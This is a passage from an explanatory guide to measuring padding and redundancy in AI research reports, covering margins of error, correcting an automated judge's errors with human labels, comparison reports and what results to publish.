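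Even a margin of 6.7 points may be slightly too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for margins that allow for clustering, and this study has 30 groups, one per report. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that the usual margins were too narrow on small samples, with or without an adjustment for clustering. Resampling can't make up for having few reports. It involves drawing 30 reports at random from the 30, allowing repeats, recalculating the noise share, and doing this thousands of times to see how much the share varies. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way, but Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary resampling also gives margins that are too narrow on small samples.

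The usual formula for the margin of error fails when faults are rare. If the labellers find no false sentences, it gives a margin of zero, as though the tool never wrote one. If they find none in 600 independent sentences, the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, puts the share of false sentences between 0 and 0.6%.

To compare two tools, the team should give both the same questions and analyze the difference in their noise shares on each question. If each tool has a margin of 6.7 points, the difference between them has a margin of 9.4 points when they answer separate questions. If they answer the same questions and their noise shares have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 6.7 points by Miller's formula. Even then, a gap between noise shares of 40% and 46% could be chance.

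### Labelling more sentences with an automated judge

An automated judge can label every sentence in the 90 reports, which is 18,000 sentences if each report has 200. The judge will make mistakes, but the team can correct for them using the 600 sentences that people have labelled.

The correction needs two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of noisy sentences that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of other sentences that it leaves alone. Suppose the judge flags 168 of the 240 noisy sentences, for a sensitivity of 0.7, and leaves alone 324 of the other 360, for a specificity of 0.9. It flags 35% of all 18,000 sentences. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

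true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge flags 35% of sentences as noise, and it catches 70% of the real noise but wrongly flags 10% of the other sentences, the true share of noise is (0.35 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.25 ÷ 0.6, or about 42%. We can check this with 1,000 sentences, of which 417 are noise. The judge would flag 292 of those and 58 of the other 583, for a total of 350, or 35%.

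*Prediction-powered inference* is more general, because it also works for measures that aren't yes-or-no, such as the minutes a reader wastes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's result for all the sentences and add the average gap between people and the judge on the sentences that both have labelled:

true share = judge's share, all sentences + (people's share − judge's share, sentences with both labels)

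On the 600 sentences, people found 40% noise and the judge flagged 34%, so the judge's figure was six points too low. Adding six points to 35% gives 41%. A newer version also weights the judge's labels according to how closely they follow people's labels.

The methods give similar estimates, but their margins differ. These assume that the sentences are independent:

| Method | Estimated noise | Margin |
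|---|---|---|
| People's 600 labels, without the judge | 40.0% | 3.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 41.7% | 5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 41.0% | 3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with adjusted weight | 40.6% | 3.1 points |

With this judge, the sensitivity and specificity correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Labelling more sentences automatically would hardly help, because the uncertainty in the human labels remains (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). Even an unlimited number of automatic labels would only reduce the margin from 5.2 to 5.0 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with chatbot answers. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested would have improved on human labels alone, though one did on an easier benchmark.

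Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when people have labelled a random sample of the same reports. Its gain here is modest, equivalent to raising the number of human labels from 600 to about 955. Arawjo advises using a judge only if the squared correlation between its labels and people's is at least 0.4, and for this judge it is 0.38. All four margins would be wider if they allowed for the resemblance between sentences. The judge also can't reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 questions unless the team gives it reports on new questions.

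Sensitivity and specificity are more useful when the human labels come from an earlier study with a different noise share. But the judge's error rates must be the same in both studies, and they may not be. Suppose two tools both produce 40% noise, but the second pads its reports so smoothly that the judge catches only half of it. The judge would flag 26% of the second tool's sentences. Correcting this with the error rates from the first tool would give 27%, so the second tool would appear to have 13 percentage points less noise.

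In a case study with real data, Fiedler (2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*) measured how well judges told right from wrong answers to biology questions, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Using one set of error rates for both models made the more accurate one look worse. A team that compares tools therefore needs human labels for each tool.

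The study also needs enough human labels of each kind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity on one dataset was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labellers could also see the judge's verdict as they worked, which may have biased their labels towards it.

Arawjo says the team should choose the sentences for human labelling at random and use different sentences to improve the judge's instructions. Otherwise it will underestimate the judge's errors. The team should also apply the correction even if the judge seems to agree well with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

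Asking the same judge to vote several times is a poor substitute for human labels because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that increasing the number of votes from one to five raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The team can calculate a margin that allows for all of this by resampling whole questions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a similar calculation for reviews of 82 scientific papers. The researchers redrew the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times and applied the correction each time.

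### Comparing with a person's report and a shorter one

A noise share of 40% is hard to judge without knowing the share in a consultant's report, which might be 35%. To measure the human share, the team can pay experts to answer some of the same questions without AI and mix their reports in with the others. Reports already on the market would be an unfair comparison because they answer different questions for different readers.

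This part of the study takes the most time. Most readers in Lee's test estimated ten hours or more per report, so ten reports would take at least 100 hours. Sampling 20 sentences from each would still leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if noise is near 40%. Ten reports could show that people write half as much noise as the tool, but not that they write slightly less.

Testing a shortened version of each report takes much less work. The team asks a language model to cut each report to half its length without adding anything, then labels 20 sentences from the result and checks it against the answer key. If noise falls from 40% to 20% and recall stays at 62%, the cut has saved the reader time without reducing how much of the answer key the report covers. If recall falls to 45%, the model has cut facts along with the padding. The labellers should also look for lost caveats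 and broken citations, which can occur when a model condenses or revises a report.

The team can also check the labels by testing readers. It gives some people the long version and others the short one, asks both groups the questions in the answer key, and times them. If the group with the short version answers just as well in less time, the missing text was noise for the purpose of answering those questions.

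### What to publish

The team should publish recall alongside the noise share, because ranking systems by noise alone can put the least complete one first. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of short medical answers from 17 systems. Experts judged between 12% and 36% of sentences unnecessary, depending on the system. The system with the lowest share also had the lowest recall of required content, at 22%. The system with the highest recall, 45%, had 26% unnecessary sentences.

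The results for one tool might look like this. The figures are invented, and the margins assume a correlation of 0.1 within each report:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool | Product, deep-research mode, model name, 2–6 November 2026 |
| Sample | 30 questions, 3 runs each, 600 sentences labelled by people |
| Average length | 5,000 words |
| Nugget recall | 62% |
| Repeated | 15% ± 4.9 points |
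| Generic | 13% ± 4.6 points |
| Off the question | 12% ± 4.4 points |
| Narrow noise (the three kinds above) | 40% ± 6.7 points |
| Unsupported | 14% ± 4.7 points |
| False | 1% (Wilson interval 0.3% to 3.5%) |
| Broad noise | 55% ± 6.8 points |
| Already known to the reader | 5% ± 3.0 points |
| Agreement between labellers | κ = 0.67, with the full table |
| Same reports cut to half length | Narrow noise 20%, recall 60% |
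| Reports by experts | Narrow noise 30%, recall 70%, 10 questions |

If the team used an automated judge, it should also publish the judge's exact version and instructions, its error rates for each tool, the method used to correct for those errors, and the number of sentences on which it gave no usable verdict. Otherwise, a later team that uses a different judge could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the tool.

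The team should also publish the questions, reader descriptions, answer keys and individual labels, with private details removed. Another team could then relabel the same sentences for a different reader, or count words instead of sentences, without running the study again. Developers can tune their tools to published answer keys, so a team that plans to repeat the test should withhold some questions.
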